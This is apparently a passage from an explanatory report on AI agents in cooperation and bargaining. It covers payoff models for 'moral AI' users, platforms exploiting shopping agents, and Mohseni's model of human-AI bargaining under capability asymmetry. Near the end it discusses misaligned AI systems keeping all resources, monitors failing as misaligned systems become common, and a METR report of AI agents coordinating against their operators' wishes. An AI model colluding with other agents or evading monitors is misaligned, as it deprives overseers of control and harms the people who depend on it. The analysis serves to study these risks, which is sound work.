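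| Conditional cooperators | People using a moral AI | Average payoff, conditional cooperators | Average payoff, selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The decline stops when one person in six is a conditional cooperator. At that point a moral AI is worth 6 × 1/6 = 1 to its first user, no more than defecting, so nobody uses one. Everyone defects, as they did at the start, but fewer people now would like to cooperate.

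Making the moral AI's restriction easier to see doesn't help in the long run. If people could recognize a moral AI only 80% of the time, its users would give up sooner, and the decline would stop at 21% instead of 16.7%.

A right to refuse may help. Suppose people can turn down a partner after seeing which AI they have, and a refusal leaves both with a payoff between 0 and 3. Everyone might then use a moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people would adopt one, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Both types would get 3, so conditional cooperators would no longer be at a disadvantage.

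However, this outcome depends on what people expect each other to do. Suppose again that a refusal is worth 0.5 and 28% of people use a moral AI. One in six of the people with unconstrained AIs is a conditional cooperator, so a moral AI's user expects 6 × 1/6 = 1 from dealing with someone who has an unconstrained AI. This is more than the 0.5 from refusing, so nobody refuses and the decline continues. Ao and Wu show that similar outcomes are possible even when refusing is worth more.

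The model gives strong reason to worry about AI agents that cooperate with everybody, but less reason to worry about agents like FairBot, which cooperate only with those that cooperate back. The speed of the decline depends on how quickly people's preferences respond to what they earn, which the model doesn't specify. The decline could be fast among firms if unprofitable ones close.

### Weaker agents and weaker parties

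Some people will have better agents than others. In Anthropic's market experiment, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices without noticing. Forethought expects negotiation and arbitration tools to help wealthy people and companies first, because they can pay for more computation.

Good market data might let a small shop compete with a rival that has a better model. Bichler and colleagues found that language models earned more than standard pricing algorithms, mostly because they adapted faster. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could work out what every possible price would have earned.

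A good agent helps less if someone else controls the market it trades in. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the same weaknesses in buyers' AI agents. For example, if shopping agents tended to choose the first item in a list, a platform could learn to charge more for the top position, and sellers could learn to pay for it and raise their prices. Buyers would be worse off, even though the platform and sellers had made no agreement that a court could find.

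The most extreme inequality might be between people and AI systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines the hope that mutual dependence will keep the two on good terms. In its model, they divide a fixed stock of resources. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks broke down, and for people this could be less than they had before AI existed.

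Suppose AI has made people so productive that they need only 20% of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If an AI that does not care about people would lose half of its output without their help, it would be willing to give up as much as 50% of the resources to keep them working. If it would lose only 10% of its output, it would give up at most 10%, which would leave people worse off than before AI. In this model, the amount an AI would give up depends on how much it still needs people, so a more powerful AI would not necessarily give up less.

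People could also get more if they were able to do damage when talks failed. If they could destroy another 15% of the AI's output, their total leverage would be 25%, enough to secure the 20% they need. But if its output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, that 15% would shrink to 1.5%.

Most people may have little leverage even while AI depends on them. If many groups can supply the same labor, the AI can play them off against each other until they get no more than they would without a deal. A small group that controlled all the advanced chips could do well for much longer, but everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill.

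Mohseni concludes that bargaining can't replace alignment, since an AI that cares about people may give them a good share even after it stops needing them. Competition between AI systems can undermine this protection too. If aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to people and misaligned ones keep everything, the misaligned ones grow faster unless they expect penalties to take at least 20% of their resources. If monitors catch them half the time, each penalty has to take 40%. Drawing the monitors from the same population of AI systems is risky, because detection becomes less likely as misaligned systems become more common in it. AI agents have already coordinated with each other against their operators' wishes, as METR reported in August 2026.

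The model assumes that AI will come to depend less on people and that people will lose something if talks fail. An AI with modest goals might leave people alone. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

### Who would use the tools in time

If people's leverage is likely to shrink, they should make binding agreements with AI systems while they can still halt development. Agreements between AI developers are also urgent because the developers are already racing each other. But the people who most need AI coordination tools may be the last to get them.

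Forethought expects businesses to adopt AI negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking on their own, because these save money. Governments face less commercial pressure, so diplomats will probably be slower than companies to adopt them. Confidential monitoring may need a large investment before it works, and many people who hadn't paid for it would benefit. Forethought therefore thinks monitoring will need funding from governments and philanthropists.

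AI developers are probably best placed to adopt AI-assisted coordination early. There are few of them, they have the strongest models, and several have already signed a safety accord. They also have the most to gain from colluding against their customers, and they can't be sure which agreements are legal.

Public bodies that already have a legal right to see private records could also start using AI auditors without waiting for a treaty or a new law. Forethought suggests working with the inspectors general who oversee US government agencies on a tool that checks whether an agency had good grounds for withholding documents. Developers could first test such tools on old cases whose internal records are now public, such as the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Inspectors would then have some experience with AI auditors before anyone relied on one to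 enforce an agreement between AI developers.
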